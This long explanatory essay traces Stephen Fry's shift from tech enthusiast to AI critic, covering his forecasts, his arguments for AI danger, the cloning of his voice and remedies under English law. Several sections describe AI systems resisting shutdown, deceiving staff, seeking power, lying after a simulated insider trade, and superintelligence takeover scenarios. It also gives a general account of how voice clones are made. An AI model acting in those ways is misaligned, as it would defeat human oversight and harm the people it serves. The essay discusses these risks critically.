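# Stephen Fry's warnings about AI danger and calls for regulation

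## How Stephen Fry went from technology enthusiast to critic

Sir Stephen Fry (born 1957) is an English actor, comedian, writer and broadcaster. He made his name in the 1980s in a double act with Hugh Laurie and in the sitcom *Blackadder*. He presented the quiz show *QI* from 2003 to 2016, narrated audiobooks of all seven Harry Potter novels, and has written novels, memoirs and retellings of the Greek myths. He is not a computer scientist, but since 2017 he has warned in lectures and interviews that artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. In October 2025 he backed a call for a conditional ban on developing its most powerful form.

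Several terms recur in Fry's warnings. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of examples. A large language model is a generative AI system trained to predict text, and it is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Fry's first lectures on AI came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they dealt with machine learning in general, along with robots and connected gadgets.

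### An early adopter

Fry bought his first computer in 1982. He told the gadget magazine Stuff that it was a BBC Micro with 32 kilobytes of memory, and that he bought it after seeing children gathered round one in a high-street shop. By his own account, in 1984 he bought the second Macintosh sold in Europe, after his friend, the novelist Douglas Adams, had bought the first. He joined text-only online services during the 1980s and was using the internet before the world wide web existed. He knew nobody else who used it, and later recalled feeling "like the only person in Britain with a tennis racket" (Fry, 2017).

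In October 2007 *The Guardian* gave Fry a weekly technology column, "Dork Talk". In the first instalment, *Welcome to dork talk*, Fry (2007) wrote, "Digital devices rock my world." He owned about ten Macs, also ran Windows and Linux, and warned readers that his admiration for Apple sometimes came close to reverence. He complained about fiddly buttons, blocky icons and grey boxes, but not about harm to society.

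By 4 February 2009 Fry had more than 110,000 Twitter followers, according to Bicheno (2009), in *Stephen Fry, the unlikely Web 2.0 pioneer*, and at a talk in London he accepted congratulations on being second only to Barack Obama. ITPro's *Stephen Fry crowned 'Vice President of Twitter'* reports two opinions from that talk that seem at odds with his later ones. He compared the internet to a city, with red-light districts and con men, and complained that people wanted to control it in ways they would never dare to control a city. He was also relaxed about copyright, and said that if someone stole large parts of his work, he would say it was a pity. He has since asked for strict rules on AI, and objected strongly when someone cloned his voice.

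A link from Fry on Twitter could bring a website two or three thousand requests a second, he said in TechRadar's *'Twitter's power is only just beginning to be discovered'*, and about half the sites went down. He thought Twitter might change politics, "not necessarily in a good way, not necessarily in a bad way". In October 2009 he announced that he was leaving Twitter after one user called his posts boring, though he later blamed this more on his own mood swings than on Twitter.

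### Pandora's jar

Looking back in 2017, Fry said of the internet, "I believed, I really believed, that humankind might well be saved." He had expected it to spread art and knowledge everywhere, connect people across the world who shared a hobby or a rare illness, and dissolve borders and tribalism. When protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used Twitter during the Arab Spring, he could not see how any tyrant or censor would survive.

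Fry uses a Greek myth to explain what went wrong. Zeus wants to punish humankind for having fire, which the Titan Prometheus stole for them (Fry later applies the Prometheus story to AI). The gods make the first woman and each give her a talent, so she is named Pandora, "all-gifted". Zeus also gives her a sealed jar. When she opens it, starvation, lies, quarrels and wars fly out. She slams the lid back on and traps the last creature, hope, inside. Fry likens the internet to the all-gifted Pandora, and its trolls, bullies, thieves, extortionists and liars to what flew out of her jar.

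The myth conveys the shock well but does not identify a cause. Fry has never been precise about when things went wrong or who was responsible. In a speech at the CogX technology festival in London, Fry (2023) first guessed at the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, then settled on 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. By then, he said, any optimistic view was "criminally naive".

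That date raises the suspicion that he turned against the internet because his side had lost two votes. Fry brought this up himself in 2017. He answered that political fortune is a wheel, so whoever is on top will soon be on the way down, and that his complaints did not depend on who was winning. That argument is rather weak. The better answer is that several of the worries he had read out a few minutes earlier were not partisan, including the grooming of children, blackmail, the sale of personal data and the fragile security of the whole network.

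Fry has continued to describe his change of mind about technology. In Norway in 2019, he said that people "fell asleep" coming into the internet age and would die if they did so again with AI, as Norwegian SciTech News (2019) reported. At King's College London in September 2024, he called himself "the chump who thought social media could save the world", according to the college's *AI development should not be left to tech companies* (2024). But he has never denied the internet's benefits. In the conversation *Damian Bradfield and Stephen Fry*, he said that the light of the internet had at first been too bright for anyone to notice its shadows, and that people now saw only the shadows and forgot the light.

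### The Hay Festival lecture, May 2017

Fry set out his view of AI at length in "The Way Ahead", a lecture he gave on 28 May 2017 at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. The organisers were marking 500 years since Martin Luther's protest against the Church, and had asked him to propose a reform of the internet.

It starts with printing. Johannes Gutenberg's press turned out indulgences, the papers by which the Church sold forgiveness of sins, and presses like it then spread Luther's attack on indulgences. From this Fry concluded that "the technology itself is neutral". The rest of the lecture leans on that premise, because if the machine is neutral then the fault lies with people who failed to prepare for it. (He later made an exception for AI.)

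He then listed the familiar troubles of the internet, from fake news to insecure jobs, and called them "small potatoes" next to what was coming. He proposed one remedy, which was for the law to class companies such as Facebook as publishers, making them liable for libels and threats as newspapers are. He thought this was almost certain to happen soon, but Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gave platforms new duties over harmful content without making them publishers.

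Fry thought the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet), robotics and AI were merging and were "now essentially one and the same thing". His example was his own Tesla, which braked, steered and remembered speed bumps by itself. To explain how the internet was spreading into household objects, he borrowed an illustration from Douglas Adams, who had found a 1930s science book that pictured the home of the future with one huge electric motor in the attic, driving every appliance by belts. Motors did transform the home, but as small parts inside the appliances. Computers later shrank into appliances too, and now internet connections were being built into fridges, locks and light bulbs. Meanwhile, chips were gaining the power that AI and robotics had always lacked, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24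 months.

This is an accurate description of a self-driving car, but it was an inaccurate forecast of how AI would reach the public, because the chatbots that did so five years later had no body or sensors.

Fry expected the merger to make much of the workforce obsolete, including office staff, with "not mass unemployment necessarily but mass redeployment certainly". He attributed this more to financial incentives than to the technology itself. He said United Airlines' share price barely moved when cabin crew appeared to drag a doctor off a plane, but American Airlines' shares plunged when it raised its staff's pay. On this reasoning, markets will reward any firm that replaces people, whatever the harm to society. Connected devices would also be an easy target for hackers, who could link thousands of them together for an attack.

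Fry said AGI would come after that and called it inevitable, citing a 2013 survey of hundreds of experts whose median forecast was 2040. He said superintelligence would follow, and perhaps the "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The survey doesn't fully support his claim, because a median is only the middle answer, he didn't indicate how widely the answers varied, and no opinion poll can show that something is inevitable.

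In the lecture, Fry also promised earlier diagnosis, faster drug development, bionic limbs and far longer lives. He directed his anger at politicians. The ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky said he skated to where the puck was going to be, but Fry said British politicians, in the middle of an election campaign, were skating "to where the puck used to be". He compared this with care for the elderly, where everyone had known for twenty years that the bill was coming and nobody had planned for it.

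Fry's thesis came down to one word, "Prepare", and his closing proposals were mild. Schools and colleges should teach pupils about the coming wave of AI and robotics, and bring people who work in those fields into the classroom. Ministers should listen to those people even when the message is unwelcome, and admit when they do not understand. His model was Winston Churchill, who visited the wartime codebreaking computer Colossus and told the Treasury to give its builders what they wanted. Fry said that cars are dangerous too, but that society responded with driving lessons and seat belts rather than giving up driving.

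BBC News' *Hay Festival 2017* (2017) called the lecture a "stark warning", but Fry also directed much of his scorn at technophobes. He said the real danger was the belief that anyone could hold back technology. "No technology has ever been stopped," he said. Someone who believes that can call for safety rules but can hardly call for a ban, so his support for a ban in 2025 was a real change of mind.

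On 25 September 2017, four months after Hay, he gave a second lecture, this time at Bell Labs, the American research laboratory. Nokia Bell Labs' *Stephen Fry "The future of humanity and technology"* describes it as a look back at how people adapted to earlier upheavals, and a guess based on that history at life among machines. His tone was a little darker than at Hay. He said the creatures in the internet's jar were nasty, but "just wait till AI has been overrun by the malicious, the greedy, the stupid". Applied Abstractions' *A tour de Fry of technology evolution* (2017) quotes his point in the discussion afterwards that a system that learns by diving into a "data lake" may pick up sewage there. As a remedy, he stressed more study of the arts and humanities, so that people would understand themselves before trying to understand machines.

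### How the 2017 forecasts turned out

At Hay, Fry predicted that AI would read medical scans so well that it would make radiologists redundant. But an economist at the University of Virginia told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that there is a shortage of them. Fry was right about AI's ability, which Knowable Magazine reports now matches or exceeds that of human physicians in the field. But he didn't account for the growing demand for health care, or for the parts of a radiologist's job other than reading images.

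He also said that lorries would drive themselves "very soon" and that Uber drivers would be redundant "in the very near future". The change he predicted has begun, but more slowly than he expected. Nine years on, Uber still depends on human drivers, although the American company Waymo runs commercial driverless taxis within defined areas of several US cities.

Fry was more careful about music. He said the day would come "in our lifetimes" when nobody could tell a machine's composition from a person's. His own evidence suggests that day had already come for short pieces in a known style. He described an experiment at the University of Oregon, some twenty years earlier, in which a pianist played one piece by Bach, one by a computer program and one by a music professor. The listeners took the computer's piece for Bach's and the professor's for the computer's. Generative AI can now turn a line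 of text into a complete song with vocals, so his forecast about music is the safest of the three. He also said that your next favourite tune would very likely be artificial, but that is a claim about taste and much harder to check.

Other forecasts from the same hour had mixed results. He expected AI to help analyze protein structures, and by the end of 2020 the AlphaFold program from Google's DeepMind was predicting them with great accuracy. He also said that the world had passed "Peak Trump" and that the rest of the president's story would dissolve into gossip, but Trump won again in 2024.

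At CogX in 2023, Fry also said he had predicted at Hay that every app and digital service would soon call its ordinary software "AI". He did make the prediction, but he misremembered where, as it is not in the published transcript of the Hay lecture. Siegel's *summing up 93* quotes it from Fry's Bell Labs talk, in which he foresaw coffee machines and Christmas trees sold as "AI enabled". He also misdated the Hay lecture slightly, placing it "seven years ago", in 2016, though both talks date from 2017.

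Fry thought the internet would end hatred and that radiologists were finished, so a critic can fairly ask why anyone should listen to him. He replied in the same speech that he is an "utterly hopeless" prophet, like everyone else interested in the field. His reply has some merit, since Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, made the same mistake about radiologists. Hinton later said that he had meant only the analysis of images.

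But if nobody can foresee what a technology will do, Fry's dread of AI in 2023 deserves no more trust than his delight in the web in the 1990s. A listener cannot simply correct for his errors either, because they don't all lean the same way. He expected too much good from the internet and expected robots to advance faster than they did. At Hay he allowed for error in only one direction, telling the audience that history would prove everything he said "an underestimation". And the lesson of Pandora's jar, that a dazzling invention can turn nasty, comes from a single disappointment with a different technology.

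The reply does support the advice to prepare. In 2024, according to the student newspaper Roar News, Fry said that people understand well enough how technology changes but are "decidedly hopeless" at predicting "how it changes us". If that is true, it makes sense to prepare for a wide range of outcomes, which doesn't require an accurate forecast. But it does not make disaster likely or justify a ban. To argue for either, Fry needs reasons drawn from AI itself and from the people who control it.

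## Why Fry thinks AI is dangerous

Fry has given four reasons for thinking AI is dangerous: it will soon do far more than it does today, it needs values that people cannot agree on, greedy people will misuse it, and it may escape human control. He has never listed them together. They come from speeches and interviews between 2017 and 2026, and they are not all consistent with one another.

### Parrots and the first motor car

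At CogX in September 2023, Fry said that chatbots were not AI "in any meaningful sense of intelligence". He borrowed the phrase "stochastic parrots" from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Bender argues that a large language model predicts likely words without understanding them, much as a parrot repeats sounds. Fry's own description was "advanced autocorrect".

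He then warned against taking comfort from this. He compared the chatbots to Karl Benz's first car, from 1885 (the published transcript has 1895). It was clumsy, smelly and unreliable, and early drivers had to be ready to mend their cars every mile or so. Nobody who saw it imagined motorways or multi-storey car parks, yet both came within Fry's grandfather's lifetime. "Technology is not a noun, it is a verb," he said, and AI would move faster than any earlier technology because AI models can improve themselves. He also pointed to the falling price of computing. By his figures, the most powerful supercomputer of 1996 cost the equivalent of $75 million today, and ten years later a PlayStation 3 matched its processing speed.

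This forecast has held up well. By late 2026, AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The parrot comparison has held up much less well. A model still picks its words by probability, but we can't tell from that how good the resulting proof or program will be.

Fry's analogy with Benz's car is incomplete as an argument about danger, though. He chose the car with hindsight. A speaker in 1970 could have said the same of Concorde, but supersonic airliners never became common. And if AI does become much more powerful, it can do more good as well as more harm, so Fry needs another reason to expect the harm.

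Fry has also become less sure that people do more than parrot when they use language. In his King's College London lecture of September 2024, quoted in MindBlog's *AI* (2024), he asked whether people's acquisition of language was any more "conscious, real and worthy than the Bayesian parroting of the LLM". "Bayesian" here means guessing from past examples. He said that hardly anyone is taught the difference between sauntering and swaggering, and that people pick it up from context, as a model does. In a 2025 interview, Philosophy Now's *Stephen Fry*, he said that people's faculty for writing might be "almost as stochastic" as the machines'.

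In a 2026 interview with Marcus Weldon, a former president of Bell Labs, Fry granted that language models resemble one narrow part of human thought, the ability to pull a mass of information into a coherent reply, according to Newsweek's newsletter *AI Impact*. But he reserves the word "intelligence" for the ability to interpret the world across many domains, which he thinks grows out of having a body and emotions. As a child he heard an archbishop of Canterbury define wisdom as "the ability to cope", and he said machines don't cope with adversity as living things do. This is more a definition than a finding, and a system that isn't intelligent in this sense could still do harm, such as emptying a bank account.

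### Moral valency

At CogX, Fry also explained why he no longer thought all technology was neutral. He said ordinary tools have no "moral valency", his term for a built-in leaning towards good or ill. The same printing press can produce Shakespeare's sonnets or *Mein Kampf*, and a gun works the same way whatever its target.

Fry argued that AI is different because it teaches itself from whatever people have written. At King's he compared this material to crude oil, and PRINT Magazine's *Meanwhile* quotes his description of it as "composed of microscopic bits of human archive" that billions of people have dropped into the sediment. It includes both John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery. A system with no moral sense has no basis for giving Mill more weight, and Fry feared that "some of the slime might stick".

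Fry proposed installing "primary directives" that an AI cannot break, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. These would state that human life is of supreme importance, that all people are of equal value and that everyone has a right to free speech. He acknowledged "the inconvenient fact that we can't agree on those values", but moved on without resolving it. He had seen the difficulty as early as 2017, when he asked at Bell Labs who would program any kind of morals into computers, according to Applied Abstractions.

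China was his main example of the disagreement. He expects its AI to rank the Communist Party above any individual, and fears an arms race as a result. He also doesn't think anyone could keep such a system at a distance. Humanists UK's *Stephen Fry warns of ethical crisis in AI* reports a podcast in which he said there is really only one internet, just as there is only one ocean, so yellow dye poured into the Pacific ends up in the Atlantic. He said liberal values "may have to be fought for".

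Fry's concession about values probably weakens his case less than it seems to. He contrasted the present with the writing of the US Constitution, when he thought a broad Enlightenment consensus existed. But the framers wrote binding rules despite being bitterly divided over slavery. Governments that disagree about free speech could likewise agree that no AI should help a stranger make nerve gas.

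The directives themselves are a bigger problem. Many of Asimov's plots involve robots that follow the laws and cause trouble anyway. Nobody knows how to install an unbreakable rule in a large language model. Developers train it on examples and feedback until it usually behaves as they want. This training gives it something like a moral valency, but not the guarantee Fry was asking for.

### The three Cs

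Somebody has to choose an AI's values, and Fry distrusts most of those who might. TidBITS's *AI* (2024) quotes the published text of the King's lecture, in which he began with the faults of the machines themselves. They can be biased, and they hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), drift (lose accuracy over time) and overfit (learn their examples so closely that they fail on new ones). He thought "a greater and more urgent problem" was their misuse by the three Cs: countries, corporations and criminals. He said greed unites all of them, whether for power, status, money or control, and concluded that "we are the danger."

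Fry was hardest on the corporations. According to King's College London, he said they cared more about developing AI's capabilities than about its safety. In a fuller version of the university's press release, he calls Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk the "worst polluters in human history".

In 2026 Fry told Newsweek that AI could produce what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "counterfeit people", imitations of human beings good enough to undermine trust online. This comes closer to a reason to fear AI than a list of bad actors does, since countries, corporations and criminals misuse telephones and banks too. AI makes deception by impersonation far cheaper, because one person with software can now run a fraud that once took a room full of callers. Fry told CogX that a clone of his voice could read out "a call to storm parliament".

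Greed does not explain everything Fry fears. In the same passage, he also mentions "moral indolence" but does not develop the idea. A reader commenting on the TidBITS article imagined a case closer to indolence than to greed. In it, an AI that runs the Texas power grid has been carelessly instructed to keep its own servers going, and it cuts off the hospitals in a power crisis.

### Loss of control

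Fry has also warned that AI might act against people without anyone telling it to. In 2019 he told an audience in Norway that artificial life might be only 20 years away. According to Norwegian SciTech News, he thought such beings would see no need for humans and might regard them as pests.

In his lecture at King's, Fry said that natural selection shaped human beings and that "we are already noticing that principle at work with machines". *Stephen Fry on AI's Ability to Manipulate and Mislead (Pshaw)* (RethinkingLife, 2025), a post on the parenting forum Mumsnet, quotes another passage from the lecture, in which anything that imperils survival is "a threat or obstacle to be dealt with". Fry said that AIs had already modified and relaunched their own code, lied to humans and concealed things from them. He cited an article in the journal *Patterns* which warned that AI deception could lead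 first to fraud and election tampering, and eventually to loss of control.

The evolutionary step is the most doubtful part of the argument. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, objects that intelligent planners decide which AIs survive, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones. Dogs also went through generations of selection, and breeders produced helpful animals such as retrievers. But the paper concedes that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral" and reproduced without supervision. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see, so an AI that hid its faults well might still survive selection.

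### The narrated video and its "70% risk"

Fry narrates a stronger version of the argument, one that does not rely on evolution, in the 16-minute 2024 video "The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all".

A capable AI agent told to cut a company's shipping costs can't do so if someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal. Getting more money, computing power and access also serves the goal, as does hiding any of this from staff who would object. Almost any other goal would give the same result. Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024) quotes the video's phrase for these steps, "the logical AI subgoals to survive, deceive, and gain power". None of them requires malice or feelings. In the video, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says people should worry about machines "not because they're conscious, but because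 they're competent". If Russell is right, Fry's doubts about whether AI is truly intelligent don't make it any less dangerous.

The video's example is an AI that made an illegal insider trade in a simulated test and then lied about it. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common it is. The general argument also has a gap, because a system with a reason to resist shutdown may still not resist if its training has made it stop when told to. The main dispute is whether training can do that reliably for systems much more capable than their trainers.

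It would be wrong to quote the script as Fry's own view, since neither Open Culture nor the viewers who discussed the video on the forum LessWrong name a scriptwriter. But he was probably more than a hired narrator. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion, *The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all*, say that he co-founded the channel. This suggests that the channel belongs to Pindex, an educational media company launched in 2016. KitGuru's *Pindex is Stephen Fry's push for curated educational media* reports that Fry handled creative direction and his co-founder, John Leaver, handled production.

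The 70% figure came from chatbots. One viewer in the LessWrong discussion reports that the video shows the words "70% chance of extinction" and attributes them to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A newer model gave 40 to 50%, then raised its figure when asked to be completely honest and blunt. In one recorded exchange, the user had asked for a "creative, conversational, entertaining, blunt, short answer". Because the answers change with the wording of the question, they are not meaningful estimates of the risk. The same viewer found other parts of the video misleading, but others in the discussion thought it was accurate on the basics, and one called it the best introduction for a lay audience.

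A human expert, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the same figure at about that time, which can cause confusion. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%, the New York Post (2024) reported. Most well-known estimates are lower. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10 to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% for Elon Musk, and more than 10% within a decade for Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. These are personal judgements that nobody can check, but even the lowest would be an intolerable level of risk for an airliner.

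### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Fry endorsed the most extreme form of the argument. He called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, "the most important book I've read for years".

The book argues that developers grow a modern AI more than they design it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can read its aims off those numbers. It may therefore end up with aims that nobody intended, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and they went on to invent contraception. Unintended aims are a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligence would have the means to achieve them, and they would almost certainly not include people. It would not need to hate people to kill them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems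 use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Nobody would survive to learn from the failure and try again.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical reassessment of that year's extinction warnings, El Louadi (2025) objects that the extinction thesis is a "speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble" and that nobody has demonstrated the probability. The objection about the bubble is weaker, because Yudkowsky was making this case long before the boom, and he and Soares want to shut the industry down. The objection about proof is serious. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses certainty, but the argument is a chain of steps about a kind of machine that nobody has built, and a mistake at any step would undermine that certainty. However, nobody could demonstrate the probability without building the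 machine, so the objection is much stronger against the claim that everyone will die than against the claim that everyone might.

The worry has also spread to people with commercial reasons to play it down. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had moved on from the subject. Six months later, Anthropic employees were saying in public that AI could kill all humans.

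### Whether people or machines are the danger

At King's College London in 2024, Fry said that people's misuse of AI was the greater problem. A year later he endorsed a book that argues a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, regardless of who owned it.

The two fears are linked as cause and effect. If greed makes companies hurry, they will skimp on safety and be more likely to lose control of what they build. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes the AI companies as going "full speed ahead, even as they practically beg for regulation". Greed explains some of that, but so does the fear of falling behind, which would also push a public-spirited company to hurry.

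The worries about control and misuse call for different remedies. An AI that always obeyed its operator would settle the worry about control, but it would also obey a dictator or a thief. An AI with the moral valency Fry wants would refuse a wicked order. But an AI that can refuse orders can also refuse to shut down, so it would need the right values, and Fry has already conceded that people cannot agree on what those are. The book argues that if nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, a well-meaning builder is as dangerous as a criminal one, and the three Cs matter mostly because they make it more likely that somebody will try to build one. Fry has not said how he would reconcile these positions. He warned about the three Cs again in his 2026 interview.

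### Prometheus and Zeus

Fry ended his CogX speech with the myth of Prometheus. In his telling, Prometheus made human beings, and Zeus tolerated them on condition that they never had fire. Fry used "fire" to mean both the ordinary kind, which makes technology possible, and a divine spark of self-awareness and creativity. Prometheus loved his creatures and stole it for them anyway. Zeus, afraid that humans would one day unseat the gods, chained Prometheus to a mountainside and sent an eagle to tear out his liver every day. Zeus's fear came true in the sense that humans eventually stopped needing the gods.

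Beethoven and the Shelleys took Prometheus as a hero of human freedom. In Fry's version, people are now the gods and AI is the creature without fire, "clever little parrots" with no awareness of themselves. TechInformed's report on the speech interprets the fire as "sentience". Some people want to give AI the fire, as Prometheus did, and others are terrified, like Zeus. Fry said that everyone must decide whether to be Prometheus or Zeus, and that "there's no right answer".

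He had told a darker version of the story in Norway in 2019, saying that the choice would settle itself because someone would steal the fire sooner or later, and that the new beings might then get rid of their makers. But Norwegian SciTech News also described him as optimistic that people's curiosity and wish to do good would help save them.

The myth fits the argument about control poorly because it makes everything depend on self-awareness, which the AI in the shipping example doesn't need. There is also unlikely to be a single theft to prevent, since AI gains its abilities gradually, with each round of training. And the gods merely faded away as people stopped believing in them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to die. Their answer is to keep the fire from the creatures, as Zeus wanted, and by endorsing their book Fry moved much closer to Zeus's position.

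## His cloned voice and AI in creative work

Most of the harms Fry warns about have yet to happen, but his voice has already been cloned with AI. At CogX on 14 September 2023, he said that he belonged to the Screen Actors Guild, the American actors' union, and that AI was one of the pressing issues in its strike. To show why, he said he would play a clip of himself narrating a documentary, followed by an AI version.

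### The Dutch resistance clip

The clip concerned Lau Mazirel, a Dutch lawyer who heard two German scientists lecture in Paris in 1937 on how they meant to purify the German race. She knew that the Dutch census recorded every citizen's religion and warned her government what the Nazis could do with that information, but the government ignored her. When the clip ended, Fry told the audience that they had already heard the AI version, and that "I said not one word of that," according to the transcript *Stephen Fry on How to use AI as a force for good* (2023).

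According to Fry, someone had built the voice from his readings of the seven Harry Potter novels, without his knowledge or permission. He had found out roughly six months earlier and sent the clip to his agents in Britain and America, who "went ballistic" because they had no idea this was possible. He told them they hadn't seen anything yet, and that deepfake video would soon be just as convincing and cost next to nothing.

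The trick worked well on stage, but it didn't test whether people can spot a clone, because Fry had just told his listeners that the voice was real.

Digital cloning was also one of the issues in the 2023 actors' strike. In *Actor Stephen Fry says his voice was stolen*, Taylor (2023) reports that actors feared studios would replicate them digitally without paying them fairly. (Fry said the strike had lasted nearly three months, but the actors had walked out only two months earlier, on 14 July.) The deal that ended the strike in November required studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay for it. It binds only the studios that signed it, so it doesn't stop anyone else from cloning an actor's voice.

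Fry did not say who made the clip. Neither Taylor's article nor the incident record kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, names a maker or mentions a lawsuit, although the record lists more than two dozen news reports. Software wrote the record's description, so the title, *Stephen Fry's Voice Illegally Cloned by AI Using Harry Potter Audiobooks*, is not evidence of a legal finding. The same software classed one of the news reports as only a "hazard", on the grounds that nobody had reported a legal violation.

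It is also unclear whether the clip ever reached the public. Many headlines said that a documentary had used the clone, but Fry said only that the AI "made that new narration". He did present a 2023 film on a closely related subject, Atticus Film TV's *Willem & Frieda*, about members of the Dutch resistance who forged identity papers for Jews and then planned to blow up the records office where the Nazis checked them. Nothing in his speech connects the clip with that film.

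### How a voice clone works

Cloning software starts with a model that has learned, from many people's speech, how written words correspond to sounds. The person making the clone then supplies recordings of the target voice. For a careful clone, they cut the recordings into short pieces, pair each with its text, and train the model further on the pairs. Audiobooks are ideal for this because a trained actor reads clearly in a quiet studio and the book provides the text. Fry's Harry Potter recordings run to more than a hundred hours.

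For a quick clone, the software reduces a short sample to a set of numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch, tone and accent, and applies them to the speech it generates. With either kind of clone, the user then types a script. The model converts each word into sounds, sets a rhythm and intonation to suit the sentence, and produces the audio without any further recording by the actor.

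Fry stressed that the clip was not a "mashup", a recording cut up and rearranged. He pointed to its Dutch and German names and ranks, such as Arthur Seyss-Inquart and *Hauptsturmführer*, which do not occur in J. K. Rowling's novels. A synthetic voice can pronounce words the speaker never recorded, whereas an editor would have to assemble them from fragments of other words. The joins are usually audible, and each fragment keeps the pitch it had in its original sentence.

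This is good evidence against splicing, but it doesn't show which recordings the maker used. Fry has narrated many other books and programmes, and he didn't explain how he knew that the voice came from Harry Potter. The names also don't rule out voice conversion, in which a person reads the script aloud and software makes their voice sound like someone else's.

### How much audio a clone needs, and whether people notice

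Ben-David (2026), in *Matt Lucas among stars calling for law to protect against AI*, reports that a few seconds of audio are enough for a basic voice clone, while a more sophisticated one may take hours of recordings. The campaign group Save Our Voices says a convincing clone needs at least about three seconds, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). A campaign has reason to choose an alarming figure, but this one is plausible. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described a system that worked from a three-second sample. So by the time Fry gave his speech, cloning a voice no longer required seven audiobooks, and people who had never recorded anything longer than a voicemail greeting were already exposed.

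Listeners are poor at recognizing AI-generated voices. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2025 that people identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. When they compared a clone with the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. Those listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake, but someone who answers a call from what sounds like a frightened relative has no such warning.

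Fry expected video to be the next shock, but Lilian Edwards, a visiting professor at Glasgow University, told The Independent that "audio fakes are where it's at", because a video gives the victim more chances to notice something is wrong. Fraudsters have also combined the two. *How to Protect Your Family From Deepfakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a scam that Australia's financial regulator warned about in August 2026, which put a synthetic voice over real footage of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to sell a fake trading platform. Scams impersonating Albanese and ten other public figures who are frequent targets account for A$7.4 million in reported losses. The trading scam is similar to what Fry described when he told CogX that a clone could make him endorse a product.

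Campaigners also say that voice-cloning scams have targeted 28% of British adults. That figure may be inaccurate. If people can't reliably recognise a cloned voice, many victims won't know they heard one, and others may mistake a human impostor for AI.

Voice cloning also has good uses. Ben-David notes that people who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease use clones to talk to their families in a familiar voice. Those people chose to have a clone made, whereas Fry complained that nobody had asked him.

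### What English law offers an actor

In response to Fry's story, the law firm Taylor Wessing said that "things are not so bleak under UK law". English law does not give people a general right to control the use of their voice or face. But a celebrity can sue for passing off, which protects a reputation with the public against anyone who trades on it by deception. The claimant has to show that they have such a reputation, that the defendant misled people into thinking the claimant had taken part or given approval, and that this caused the claimant damage.

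The racing driver Eddie Irvine won a case of this kind against the radio station Talksport, which had doctored a photograph to make him appear to be listening to the station. Rihanna won another against Topshop, which had sold clothes with her picture on them. When companies sold ringtones that imitated famous voices, a threatening letter was usually enough to stop them. Taylor Wessing sees no reason why courts should treat an AI voice differently.

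A documentary sold with narration in Fry's cloned voice would fit these precedents well, because his voice is famous, narration is part of his living, and viewers would assume he had agreed to it. A clip made as an experiment and passed around would fit badly, because it would have misled no customers. His chances therefore depend a good deal on whether anyone ever released the narration, which is still unknown.

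Fry imagined a clone of his voice reading out a call to storm Parliament, or pornography. He could probably sue for defamation over the first, and the second might also invade his privacy. The advertising industry's code urges marketers to get written permission before they refer to a public figure.

Performers' rights offer Fry limited help. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an actor can stop people copying a recording of a performance without consent. But the Act does not protect the sound of his voice, and the new narration contains none of his recordings. A stronger argument would be that someone must have copied the audiobooks to train the software, but he would have to prove that this happened and that it took place in Britain.

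Lewis Silkin's *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers as part of its campaign* (2023) warns that copyright may give performers no clear remedy, but points out that data protection law lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so Fry could ask for recordings of his voice to be erased. Deleting them would not necessarily delete a clone already trained on them.

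All of these remedies depend on knowing whom to sue or write to. After Scarlett Johansson turned down OpenAI's request to use her voice, the company released a chatbot with a voice very like hers. It withdrew the voice in 2024 after her lawyers got in touch, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). Johansson knew which company to contact, but Fry has not said publicly that he knows who made his clone.

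The law firm Taylor Wessing thought that celebrities should direct their outrage at the lack of protection for the dead. British law doesn't require producers to ask a dead actor's heirs before recreating the actor with AI. The family of James Alexander Gordon, who read the football results on the radio for decades, agreed to an AI version of his voice, but the producers might not have needed their permission. The firm doesn't discuss a bigger gap in protection, which affects ordinary people. The law of passing off protects commercial reputations, so someone without one has little basis for a claim.

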